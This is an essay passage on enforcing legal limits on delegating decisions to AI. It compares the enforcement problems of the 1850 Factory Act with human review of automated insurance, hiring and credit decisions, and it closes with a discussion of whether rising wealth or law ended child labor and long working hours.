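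Local courts gave the inspectors little help. Horner brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, and the magistrates supported him in one. Some of those magistrates were mill owners themselves. At Stockport, a cotton spinner named Eskrigge asked the inspector to approve a relay scheme, and the inspector refused. Eskrigge then sat in judgment on another spinner accused of using the same scheme, acquitted him, and introduced it in his own mill. Prosecution could still succeed. Magistrates at Blackburn fined one firm £70 in a case covering fifty alleged offenses, which came to only 28 shillings per offense.

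In the test case Ryder v. Mills, the Court of Exchequer ruled for the owners on February 8, 1850. Baron Parke, who gave the judgment, said the court strongly suspected that Parliament had meant to forbid relays. But the 1844 Act only fixed when everyone's hours began, without requiring them all to end together. The court would not punish an owner under a law that did not plainly forbid what he had done. An earlier version of the bill had contained the missing requirement.

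Four days later, Lord Ashley, who led the ten-hour campaign in Parliament, asked Grey whether the government would repair the law (Hansard). Lord Stanley told the House of Lords that he had never been very optimistic about the Ten Hours Act, but that it had worked well for workers and employers, and that it would be lamentable if a technicality defeated it (Hansard).

### The remedy of 1850

Ashley's amendment aimed to make the ten hours continuous, but the lawyers who studied it decided that no single clause could do that. Grey blamed the fifteen-hour range. The Act of 1850 therefore allowed women and teenagers to work only from six to six or from seven to seven, with an hour and a half for meals and a stop at two o'clock on Saturdays. This left ten and a half hours of work in a full day, so nobody had to add up a worker's hours any more. If a mill opened at six, an inspector who saw a woman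 at her loom at half past six in the evening knew she was working illegally, whatever she had done earlier.

| Rule | What broke it | What an inspector had to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hours' work, 1847 | An eleventh hour, at any time from 5:30 a.m. to 8:30 p.m. | One person's movements over as much as 15 hours |
| Fixed working day, 1850 | Any work by a woman or teenager outside the fixed hours | One such worker at a machine after closing time |
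| Stopping the engines, proposed in 1853 but not passed | An engine running after 5:30 p.m. | The noise of the engine |

A mill running in the evening was not complete proof of a violation, because men could lawfully work later than women and teenagers, and until 1853 children could help them. In July 1850, 3,742 children in 257 mills were doing so. But women and teenagers made up about two-thirds of textile workers, and few mills could run for long without them, so a running engine gave an inspector good reason to go in. The workers' committees wanted Parliament to require mills to stop their engines in the evening. Parliament refused in 1853 and again in 1855, largely because this would have openly limited the hours of adult men.

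Owners continued to cheat on a smaller scale. Some started a quarter of an hour early, finished a quarter of an hour late and took a few minutes from each meal. The inspectors calculated that this added 5 hours and 40 minutes a week, or 27 working days a year. This cheating was hard to prosecute, since an owner could post a lookout and stop the engine when an inspector came into view. One owner told an inspector that ten extra minutes a day would earn him £1,000 a year. Still, the cheating added about 9% to the legal week and did not make the law meaningless, as relays had.

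The remedy was a cruder rule, which Parliament accepted because inspectors could check it. It added two hours to the legal working week and banned all relays, including those that owners ran honestly. Grey himself believed that a properly regulated relay system need not harm anyone's health. An owner who gave every woman exactly ten hours of work, some of them in the evening, had complied with the 1847 Act but now had to stop.

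Parliament passed factory laws, and they stayed in force for 17 years, while many violations were nearly impossible to prove. For the laws to work, however, inspectors had to be able to detect violations, and Parliament made some easier to detect by changing what counted as a violation. Whether legislators could do the same for AI depends on what an inspector can find out about an automated decision.

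### What an inspector could see in an automated office

Suppose a law requires that a doctor make every decision to refuse a health insurance claim. An inspector who visits the insurer could collect a good deal of evidence.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A named approver | Who answers for the decision | Whether that person read the file |
| A log | When someone opened and signed the file | What they thought about in between |
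| Staffing | The most time that people can have spent on each case | How they spent it |
| Overruled recommendations | How often people disagreed with the system | Whether they agreed in the other cases or just went along |
| Computing use | Roughly how much work the machines did | Whether the result was advice or a decision |

Staffing is the closest equivalent to Horner's lit windows. If the insurer refuses 500,000 claims a year and employs five doctors to decide them, each working 1,600 hours, they have 58 seconds for each claim. If it takes ten minutes to read a file, software must be making most of the decisions. The inspector can work this out from the payroll and the number of refusals, without opening any files. But the calculation can't prove that oversight is real, because sixty doctors would have more than eleven minutes a claim and could still sign whatever the software proposed.

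*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), published by ProPublica, reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. Software picked out claims where the treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system helped it pay doctors faster. Every refusal had a qualified doctor's name on it, and the timing came from internal documents that an outsider would not normally see.

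Signatures caused the same trouble in the 1830s. The 1833 Act required two hours of schooling a day for mill children, with a voucher from the teacher as proof. When Horner received a voucher signed with a mark, he asked the schoolmaster to read it aloud, and the man admitted he couldn't. At another mill the school was in the coal-hole, where the stoker heard lessons between feeding the fire. Horner's simple reading test exposed the first case, but a similar test would be less reliable today because a doctor asked to explain a refusal can read out the explanation the software wrote.

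### Reviewers who follow the machine

Oversight can become nominal even when no one means to cheat. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when they have evidence that it is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether flawed AI advice would make doctors in Pakistan less accurate. All 44 doctors had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% among doctors with sound advice and 73.3% among those with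 flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors given flawed advice did worse despite their training and having more than twelve minutes a case. However, the sample was small, and a doctor may be more careful with a real patient.

In a larger experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with a system that had no racial preference, people chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the system favored one group, they favored it too, in some conditions up to 90% of the time. The recommendations could sway even people who thought poorly of them.

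That last finding points to a difficulty that no mill inspector had. A girl who had worked eleven hours knew it and could say so if she dared. A hiring manager whose choices follow the software may believe that they are her own. Her log would look fine too, because she opened every file, took her time and made the final choice.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and others require that human input be "meaningful". Green concluded from the available research that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. People defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the decision worse. He also argued that oversight requirements can do harm by making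 it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system and then blame the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes. He would require an agency to show that the proposed oversight works, and then submit the plan to public review, before it adopts a system.

Reviewers don't always accept a tool's recommendation. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding which defendants to release before trial. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, calculated that 90% of defendants would have been released without putting up money if judges had followed the recommendations. Judges released 29% on those terms at the first decision, so they were plainly deciding for themselves. But they were elected officials with secure positions who would take the blame if a released defendant committed a crime, and the tool was a simple points system. A clerk with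 a daily quota, using software that is nearly always right, has much less reason to resist.

An inspector can therefore learn something, but not enough, from how often people overrule a system. The bank reviewer described earlier, whose software erred in 2% of cases, would overrule it in about 2%, and half of those overrulings would be mistakes. A colleague who reads none of the cases, but has heard that inspectors look for disagreement, could overrule the software in a random 2% and have a record that looks the same.

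### How the law defines the human role

European law has been trying the longest to define when a person has really made a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions exist for contracts, consent and specific laws, usually with a right to human review. The word "solely" leaves room for evasion, since a company could add one employee who clicks "approve" and say that the decision was no longer fully automated.

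The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

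Like the 1850 remedy, the ruling directs attention to something an inspector can measure, in this case how closely the bank's decisions follow the scores, rather than to what a loan officer was thinking. But this measure has the same weakness as the overruling rate, because a careful bank with an excellent score would also follow it nearly always. The court also did not say how much reliance is too much, so national courts have to judge this case by case. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that people had played little more than a symbolic part in Uber's decisions to dismiss several drivers, who had to sue to find that out.

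Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Other articles require automatic logs and require organizations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

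An inspector could check most of this by looking for the stop button, the training records and the logs. But Article 14 mainly requires that a person be able to intervene, so a company could comply fully while its reviewers accept every recommendation. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, the Act also requires, in most cases, that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule is easier to enforce, but both people could still defer to the system.

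American lawmakers have produced a much wider variety of rules. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, Khan (2026) sorts state and federal measures into four kinds, which differ considerably in what an inspector could check.

The weakest rules require only some human review. A 2025 Virginia law says that AI may not make critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement", which a glance at the screen might satisfy. Under some bills, any human review also exempts a business from disclosing that it used AI, so even a cursory look can become a loophole, as Khan points out. Such an exemption gives a company a reason to keep a reviewer and to make the review as short as possible.

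Other bills give workers authority over the system, for example by letting nurses and doctors override its advice. An inspector can confirm from the policy manual that this right exists, but not that people feel free to use it. An early version of a California bill on critical infrastructure addressed this by banning performance targets that might push workers to accept a model's recommendations. Targets leave written records, so this ban would have been one of the easier rules to enforce, but the later version dropped it.

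A third approach is to require the reviewer to do independent work. Under a 2026 California bill, managers who use an algorithm's recommendation to fire someone would have to gather their own evidence about that worker. The evidence should exist as a dated document that an inspector could ask for. The manager could have AI write the document too, but someone would at least have to produce records of the worker's conduct that the worker could dispute.

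The strictest measures ban AI from particular tasks. Khan cites a 2025 Texas law that prohibits using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits, and an Illinois bill that lists nursing tasks, such as deciding whom to discharge, that AI may not perform. Under a ban, any use of the software is a violation, so an inspector doesn't have to determine whose judgment settled the matter. A ban works best against a large system that a company has bought and connected to its records, but poorly against a doctor who describes the case to a chatbot on her own phone.

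### Better records, and chips that can be counted

One reasonable objection is that digital offices are much easier to inspect than cotton mills were, at least for how long people worked or how many cases they handled. Horner had clocks, registers and the word of frightened workers. Office software can record when a reviewer opened each page of a file, what she changed and how long she took. Instead of visiting three mills a day, an inspector can examine every decision a company made in a year, perhaps with AI to help.

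The records have to be accurate, and the company being inspected usually owns them. Regulators have dealt with this problem in trucking. Trucks in Europe carry tachographs, sealed devices that record how long a driver has been at the wheel, and since December 2017 most American long-distance trucks have had to carry electronic logs in place of paper ones. An AI law could similarly require that logs go straight to a regulator or an outside custodian, so that nobody could rewrite them later. But the devices in trucks measure the driving hours that the law limits, while no device measures whether a reviewer made up her own mind.

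Supporters of limits also point to computing power, which is physical and hard to hide. Advanced AI runs on specialized chips that few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Governments already track the chips. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The rule closes a gap that let Chinese laboratories rent access abroad to chips they could not import.

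Even the counting is imperfect. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. If the rule worked perfectly, American officials would know how much computing power every Chinese company rents, and so the scale of its AI work. But they still would not know whether the company was designing drugs or approving loans or, if it was approving loans, whether a loan officer read the results.

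Many of the decisions that people most want to reserve for humans need very little computing. American federal courts sentence more than 60,000 people a year. If an AI system took a minute and a half on one advanced chip to read a case file and propose a prison sentence, that chip could get through all of them in about nine weeks. Large data centers hold tens of thousands of such chips, so nobody would notice the extra load. The chip also does the same work whether the judge weighs the proposal carefully, signs it unread or never sees it.

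In 1850, a running mill was useful evidence that women and teenagers were at work, because the machines could not run for long without them. A data center can run whether or not people are making the decisions, so its activity doesn't show which is the case. Counting chips is better suited to a broad limit, such as a cap on how much work an entire economy hands to AI, but a cap set in chips would allow more delegation each year as the same chips came to do more work.

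### Rules that copy the 1850 remedy

Legislators could still follow Parliament's example and replace a question about judgment with one that an inspector can answer. The simplest rule is a minimum review time. If the law required ten minutes for each refused claim, an inspector could tell from the payroll that the insurer with five doctors was breaking it, and Cigna's 1.2-second reviews would have been illegal regardless of what the doctors were thinking.

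But Parliament limited hours because long hours were the harm. Minutes spent on a file are only a sign of what legislators care about, and a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. The Pakistani doctors would easily have met a ten-minute rule. Electronic logs in American trucks are a warning. *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) found that drivers obeyed the limits on their hours better once the logs became compulsory, but accidents did not fall. Drivers for small firms sped more, apparently to make up for lost time.

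A caseload cap is harder to evade than a minimum time, because an inspector can check it from staff lists. Since 2005, California has required hospitals to have at least one nurse for every five patients on general wards, and its nurses look after fewer patients than nurses in states without such a rule. If a doctor could decide at most 20 refusals a day, an insurer with 500,000 a year would need about 114 doctors. At $250,000 each, they would cost $57 a refusal, up from $2.50 when there were five. The insurer would therefore have a strong incentive to evade the cap, perhaps by classifying refusals as "requests for more information", as mill owners had reclassified working hours as rest. Even if the insurer complied, the cap would give doctors time to think without ensuring that they used it.

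A third possibility is to require the reviewer to record a provisional decision before the system displays its own, with a log showing which came first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a version of this, along with other ways of making people think first, on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than simply explaining the advice did, although people liked the most effective designs least. The log would also let inspectors count how often the final decision follows the system when the reviewer initially disagrees. If that happens in 98 of 100 such cases, the system is deciding nearly all the disputed cases, which may be justified if it is usually right. The drawback is that a person has to do the whole job before the AI can help, which gives up most of the time that the AI could save.

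Regulators could also test reviewers directly. Airports test baggage screeners by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording who spots them. Similarly, a regulator could slip 50 claims with known errors into an insurer's queue. A careful reviewer might catch half of them, while someone who overrules the software at random in 2% of cases would catch about one. This is the best way to tell apart the two bank reviewers whose records looked alike. But it only works for cases with a clear right answer, which rules out many of the decisions people most want to reserve for humans, such as whether a man deserves three or four years in prison.

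For decisions like that, the law can require the person to decide in public. A judge who has to hear the defendant, question the lawyers and give reasons in open court shows everyone present whether she understands the case. Hearings are far too slow for 500,000 insurance claims, so this requirement suits only narrow limits on delegation. A hearing also doesn't reveal who drafted the reasons beforehand. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations, and later told a senator that their staff had used AI in drafting them. Lawyers in the cases had noticed the errors, and would have had no reason to ask about the drafting if the rulings had been accurate.

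## Whether rising wealth or the law ended child labor and long hours

Factory inspectors missed so many violations that they can hardly have ended child labor by themselves, yet it nearly ended in the industrial countries. According to *Child Labor in the United States* (Whaples, 2005), the share of American boys aged 10 to 15 who worked fell from 32.5% in 1880 to 6.4% in 1930, and the share of girls fell from 12.2% to 2.9%. Over the same fifty years, incomes rose a great deal and nearly every state passed a child labor law.

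On one account, rising wealth was the main reason child labor ended. Parents took their children out of the mills once they could live on adult wages, new machines reduced the need for child workers, and legislators banned a practice that was already disappearing. Whaples reports that most economic historians lean this way. On the other account, employers would have kept hiring children because they were cheap, and poor parents would have kept sending them, if the law had not stopped both. If the law only confirmed a change that had already happened, it is a weak precedent for limiting delegation to AI, as are shorter hours that paid for themselves.

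### Children in the British mills

The argument that wealth and machinery ended child labor in Britain draws heavily on *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (Nardinelli 1980). Nardinelli argues that child labor in textiles began to decline decades before the 1833 Factory Act, and that the Act at most sped up the decline. The factory inspectors' returns show a sharp fall after they began enforcing the Act, with children under 13 making up 15.9% of textile workers in 1835, before enforcement, 7.9% in 1838 and 6.8% in 1850. But technology was also changing who worked in the mills. Early mills ran on water power and were often on remote streams with few adults nearby, so owners brought in children, many of them from workhouses. Steam power let owners build in towns, where more adults lived. Nardinelli estimates that in 1835 children were about 21% of workers in water-powered mills and 14% in steam-powered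 ones.

False ages may also explain part of the sudden drop after 1835. A ten-year-old with a certificate for a thirteen-year-old would no longer have been counted among the younger children, even if he still worked at the same machine.

*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) checked another official count, the 1851 census, against mill records. The law required mills to keep an age certificate and a school attendance register for each child under 13. Suitable records survive from two large cotton firms, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire. The paper matched 184 children who worked there in the week of the census to their census returns. Only 116 had a job listed. Nearly all of the other 68 (37% of the total) were listed as scholars.

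Parents tended to leave out the jobs of younger children. The Booth family's entry listed Lydia, 15, and Charles, 14, as cotton factory workers and Eliza, 12, and Mary, 9, as scholars, but the mill's records show that Eliza and Mary worked too. "Scholar" was partly true, since the law required these children to attend school for three hours a day, but they usually worked for six and a half.

If families elsewhere did the same, between 58,000 and 72,000 children under 13 worked in English and Welsh textiles in 1851. The lower figure corrects the count for cotton alone, and the higher one corrects it for all textiles. Both exceed the 56,000 that inspectors counted in 1835. Children's share of the Strutts' workforce did not fall steadily either. By the Strutts' own figures, it was 18% in 1838, 22% in 1841 and 11.5% in 1844, and the number of children then stayed about level until 1860.

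These findings fit neither account well. The two firms had some of the best machinery in the country, so if machines were replacing children, they should have done so there first. Yet Quarry Bank still had 36 children under 13 among its 406 workers in 1851. Improved spinning frames broke fewer threads and no longer needed children to mend them, but the mill had grown, and it employed children in winding, carding and other kinds of spinning instead. The law had not removed children from these mills either. Large firms could most easily obey it, because they could run a school and organize children into half-day shifts.

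The law did more for children, however, than a count of child workers shows. The Acts of 1833 and 1844 shortened the working day of nine-year-olds without trying to end their work, and the 1844 Act even lowered the starting age to 8. If an owner replaced one child who worked thirteen hours a day with two who each worked six and a half, the number of child workers would double, but each would work half as long.

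Children's share of the workforce probably fell too. Textile mills employed about 350,000 people in 1835 and 600,000 in 1850, so 58,000 to 72,000 children would have been 10 to 12% of the workforce in 1850, down from 16% in 1835. The comparison is rough because the corrected figures leave out Scotland and Ireland and include some children who spun or wove outside factories. The correction is also based on 184 children at two unusual firms, so it may not fit the rest of the industry.

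The lasting fall at the Strutt mills came after 1860. British wages rose over the following decades, and from 1880 the law required all children to attend school until at least age ten. Britain's history alone therefore isn't enough to separate the effects of wealth and law. The American states come closer to an experiment, because they passed similar laws at different times.

### Thirteen-year-olds in America

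By 1900, 24 American states had set a minimum age for factory work, and 17 more did so in the next ten years. Simply comparing child labor before and after each law would credit the law with any fall that rising wages had caused. To avoid this, Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, used the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910 to make three comparisons at once. She compared 13-year-olds, whom a minimum age of 14 barred from factory work, with 14-year-olds, whom it did not, both before and after the laws and in states with and without them.

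Suppose that in a state that adopts the limit, the share of 13-year-olds at work falls by 5 percentage points and the share of 14-year-olds, whom the limit doesn't cover, falls by 4. Most of the fall among 13-year-olds must then have another cause, and the law can explain at most 1 point. If the share of 13-year-olds at work also fell by half a point more than the share of 14-year-olds in states without a law, the law can explain at most half a point. Moehling found little such effect and concluded that the age limits contributed little to the long decline in child labor.

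Bugni (2009), in *Child Labor Legislation*, objects that comparing children covered by a ban with slightly older children can misjudge the ban's effect. If a ban on hiring 13-year-olds makes labor scarce and raises adult wages, some parents will keep their 14-year-olds at home as well. Work then falls at both ages, and the comparison can show no effect even though the law caused both declines. Employers who lose their 13-year-olds may also hire more 14-year-olds, which makes the law look more effective than it was. Bugni estimates that the laws reduced children's work in general but not in manufacturing, the sector they restricted. This result is odd enough to suggest that data from this period can't settle the question.

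In *The Decline of Child Labor in the U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Canning Industry*, Brown, Christiansen and Philips (1992) found that new technology did more than the law to remove children from canneries between 1880 and 1920, because it shifted demand toward adult workers. Laws did restrict child labor in canneries that still used old methods, but economic development often had to come first, because canners who depended on cheap labor at harvest time resisted regulation. Florence Kelley, a former factory inspector who campaigned against child labor, complained in 1912 that a legislature had "held perishable fruits and vegetables in higher esteem than perishable women and girls".

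The effect of the laws is much easier to see by 1920, after a decade in which states tightened them and enforced them more strictly. Manacorda (2003), in *Child Labor and the Labor Supply of Other Household Members*, used the 1920 census to compare the share of children working at each age across states with different minimum working ages. In states with a minimum of 14, almost no 13-year-olds worked, and the share began to climb at 14. Reaching the legal age added about 4 percentage points a year to the growth in children's employment where the minimum was 12, and about twice as much where it was 14. The estimates barely changed when he compared siblings in the same home, so they can't simply reflect richer families in stricter states.

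Parents could have hidden illegal work from the census taker, as many seem to have done in 1851. Manacorda replies that older teenagers in the stricter states worked more than those elsewhere, as if catching up, and that lies about younger children would not produce this pattern. He considers this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. Better records helped enforcement, as a state's minimum age did more than twice as much to prevent illegal work when the state had registered the child's birth.

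Earlier researchers used samples of the census. Russo and Feigenbaum (2020), in *Regulating Child Labor*, used the complete returns for 1880, 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1930, and found that the child labor and schooling laws had large effects. The effects were concentrated in cities, especially the largest, and among children whose parents were immigrants or worked in manufacturing. They were mixed among Black children and rural white children.

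The larger data could change the answer because a small sample can miss an effect limited to one group. Suppose a law halves child labor among the quarter of children who live in cities and does nothing for the rest. If both groups started at the same rate, the national rate falls by only an eighth. In a small sample, that drop is easy to mistake for chance, and there may be too few city children to examine separately. The actual national effect may also have been small, since *Were School Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective and for Whom?* (2009) puts the reduction in child labor between 1900 and 1920 at 2 to 4%.

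Farm work explains much of the gap between the large effect in cities and the small effect overall. According to Whaples, about 70% of working boys were in agriculture in 1880 and about 75% in 1930. Farm work therefore occupied about 23% of all boys aged 10 to 15 in 1880 and 5% in 1930, a drop that accounts for 18 points of the 26-point decline in the percentage of boys who worked. Schooling laws applied to farms, at least on paper, but factory laws did not, so most of the decline took place where minimum working ages had little force.

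The effects of wealth and law are also hard to separate because wealth helped to produce the law. Lleras-Muney, in *Were Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective?*, found that richer states passed stricter laws. She also found that requiring one more year of school increased children's eventual schooling by about 5%, and saw no sign that the laws had merely followed a rise in schooling already under way.

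### A ban that stops being needed

*The Economics of Child Labor* (Basu and Van, 1998) describes an economy in which ending child labor takes both wealth and law. Basu and Van assume that parents send a child to work only if the family would otherwise be too poor, and that employers can replace children with adults. When every child works, the extra labor keeps adult wages low, so parents need their children's earnings. If no children worked, labor would be scarcer and adult wages higher, and parents might not need that income.

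Suppose each family has one adult and one child, and the parent keeps the child at home if the adult wage is at least 100. A child does half as much work as an adult for half the pay. If every child works, the extra labor lowers the adult wage by 18%, as in the earlier voting model. The outcome depends on how productive the economy is.

| Productivity | Adult wage if no child works | Adult wage if every child works | Family income if every child works | Result without a law |
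|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 73 | 110 | Every child works |
| Middle | 110 | 90 | 135 | Either outcome can last |
| High | 130 | 106 | 159 | No child works |

In the poorest economy, a ban cuts a family's income from 110 to 90, which is less than it needs, so parents have a strong reason to break the law. In the richest, a ban changes nothing. In the middle one, a ban can move the whole country from a lasting outcome in which children work to one in which they don't. The adult wage rises from 90 to 110, and parents no longer want to send their children to work. Families have less money than before, but Basu and Van assume that parents who can get by would rather keep the child at home. The legislature could then repeal the ban, and no child would go back to work.

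No family could reach that outcome alone, because withdrawing one child from work has almost no effect on wages. The families' problem resembles the race to the bottom between the two firms in the first section, but it is easier to solve. Each firm gained 3 by delegating, regardless of what its rival did, so the fine had to stay in force indefinitely. In the middle row of this table, families have no reason to send their children back to work once everybody complies. A labor law that worked this way would be a poor precedent for limits on AI that competitors will always gain by breaking.

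Basu and Van suggest that Britain may have passed through three stages, with only the bad outcome possible in the early nineteenth century, both possible in the middle of the century, and only the good one possible by the start of the twentieth. On that view, laws were premature at first and unnecessary by the end. This is a conjecture in a footnote, and the American figures for 1920 do not fit the idea that a ban was no longer needed. If parents no longer wanted their children to work, turning 14 should have made little difference, but in states with a minimum age of 14, children began to take jobs at that age. Bugni, however, concluded that the earlier laws had reduced girls' work by changing the labor market rather than by restraining families.

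The model also shows why a ban needs a wide scope. If the ban covers fewer than two-thirds of employers in this example, those employers can hire adults while the rest hire all the children, and the amount of child labor stays the same. Something similar happened in Bangladesh in the 1990s, when US Senator Tom Harkin proposed banning imports made with child labor. Garment factories dismissed children in anticipation, and some of the children moved to worse work, such as breaking bricks or prostitution.

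### More money in the family

Modern data allow a more direct test of whether parents take their children out of work when they can afford to. The economist Eric Edmonds followed families in Vietnam through the 1990s, when the economy grew fast and child labor fell by nearly 30% in about five years. Among families that escaped poverty, higher spending per person could account for about 80% of the decline. Edmonds and Norbert Schady later found that cash payments to poor families in Ecuador greatly reduced the number of children in paid work.

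American families in 1920 seem to have had similar priorities. Manacorda found that when more children in a household worked, the others were less likely to need a job and more likely to be in school, while their parents worked no less. Parents appear to have spent one child's earnings on the others' education, which suggests that they sent children to work out of need.

But a richer economy also offers children better wages. *Skill Formation, Child Labor, and the Schooling Consequences...* examines American farm counties during the First World War, when crop prices soared. Teenagers with greater exposure to the boom completed 0.27 to 0.47 fewer years of school, because their labor had become more valuable. Small sums may also fail to change whether a family sends its children to work. Between 1910 and 1920, forty states began to pay pensions to poor mothers, partly to keep their children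 out of work, but child labor fell no faster where the pensions were more generous. The payments were small and reached few families, and most states did not require recipients' children to attend school.

A weakly enforced ban can increase child labor among families close to subsistence, according to research on India's ban described by the Cato Institute. An employer who risks a fine pays children less, and a family that depends on their wages may then send another child to work. In 2014, Bolivia instead legalized and regulated work by some children under 14. VoxDev reports that those children became almost 4 percentage points less likely to work, a fall of about 22%.

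Free schooling may help poor families more than a ban on child labor. Krueger and Donohue's *On the Distributional Consequences of Child Labor Legislation* compares the two in a model based on the United States around 1880. Free education produced a gain worth about 3% of consumption, while a ban caused a small loss because poor families gave up earnings without getting much more schooling. These results come from a model rather than observed families, but they help explain why minimum working ages worked better once states had built schools and made children attend them.

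### Shorter hours

Working hours have a different history, because the adults who work them also decide how to spend the pay. The economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimated that a full-time American production worker worked about 3,100 hours a year in 1870 and fewer than 2,000 in 2000. In Germany the figure fell from about 3,300 to about 1,500. Much of the American decline came between 1913 and 1929, when the usual week fell from about 58 hours to about 48.

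Higher pay has two opposite effects on hours. A worker who earns $10 an hour for a 60-hour week makes $600. If the wage doubles, the worker can cut the week to 45 hours and still make $900. Economists call this the income effect, in which people with more money can afford more free time. But an hour off now costs $20 in lost pay instead of $10, which is a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect. Theory alone can't determine which effect will be stronger. Over the long run the income effect has usually been stronger, though not by much. If hourly pay rises tenfold and hours fall by 40%, the worker still earns six times as much and has taken most of the gain as money rather than free time.

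The textile workers of Lawrence, Massachusetts, were too poor to want shorter hours in exchange for lower pay. Schuman (2017), in *History of child labor in the United States*, recounts how a state law cut the mills' working week from 56 hours to 54 in 1912. The owners cut weekly pay to match, and thousands of workers walked out over a loss of less than 4% of their weekly wages. They wanted the shorter week with no loss of pay, and after about two months on strike they won a raise.

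Even workers who can afford a shorter week usually can't choose one on their own. Mill workers had to keep the same hours because one engine ran all the machines, and today an employee who asks to work a fifth fewer hours may lose a promotion to someone who doesn't. Rising pay can therefore make many workers want shorter hours that they can get only through a law, a union agreement or a tight labor market. All of these contributed after the First World War. Germany and France passed laws for an eight-hour day. The United States had no general limit on men's hours in private industry, but its working week fell about as far.

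American pay has risen a great deal since the 1940s, but the standard full-time week is still 40 hours, the point at which the 1938 law requires overtime pay. Western Europeans, who are no richer, have taken much more of their gains in vacations and shorter weeks. Edward Prescott attributed most of the difference to Europe's higher taxes on earnings, which reduce the reward for an extra hour of work, while Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote gave more weight to unions and labor regulation. Working hours differ by several hundred a year among rich countries with similar technology, so whichever explanation is right, wealth makes short hours possible but does not determine how short they will be.

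### How much the laws owed to growth

Countries could pass labor laws before they were rich. Parliament limited children's hours in 1833, when Britain's income per person was well below India's today. Wealth was closer to a precondition for laws that ended child labor altogether. The early Acts left families part of their children's wages, whereas a full ban took away all of them. The states and countries that passed and enforced full bans were mostly richer ones.

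Wealth probably accounts for more of the long decline in child labor than the law does. Most of the American decline took place on farms, and child labor in Vietnam fell within a few years as families became less poor. The law had its clearest effect in cities with factories, inspectors and schools, where it kept children out of jobs they would otherwise have taken. Wealth seems to explain less of the change in adult hours. It gave people a reason to want more free time, but how much they got depended on their laws and unions.

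It is harder to say whether a strict labor law could have lasted without growth, because the countries that kept such laws for generations also became much richer. Rich countries can still loosen their rules. CSG Midwest's *Child Labor Laws Revisited* (2026) describes how Midwestern American states have recently loosened some limits on young people's work while adding safeguards elsewhere, such as for children who appear in online videos. These changes mostly concern teenagers with part-time jobs, and few American parents would now send a ten-year-old to a factory even if the law allowed it.

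Mill owners still had good reason to hire children, who were cheap and learned the trade young, but they needed parents willing to send them. As wages rose, fewer parents were willing, which prevented much of the child labor that inspectors would otherwise have had to stop. AI is supplied by companies that earn more when their customers delegate more work, so economic growth gives them no similar reason to withdraw it.

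## Whether wealth created by AI would make restraint affordable

As people in the industrial countries grew richer, they took part of the gain as free time and sent their children to school instead of to work. AI could make them richer still, and much faster. A society with many times today's income ought to be able to give up some of the extra output to keep people in charge of its important decisions, even if the companies that sell AI would prefer otherwise.

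### The case for optimism

An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty. Economists often assume that doubling a person's income adds the same amount to well-being whether that income starts at $20,000 or $200,000. The society described earlier, which reserves 5% of its work for people while AI does the rest a hundred times faster, becomes 16.8 times richer than it was before AI, when it could have become 100 times richer. Under the first assumption, it gets 61% of the possible gain in well-being from 17% of the possible output. If each doubling of income instead adds half as much well-being as the one before, it gets 95% of that gain.

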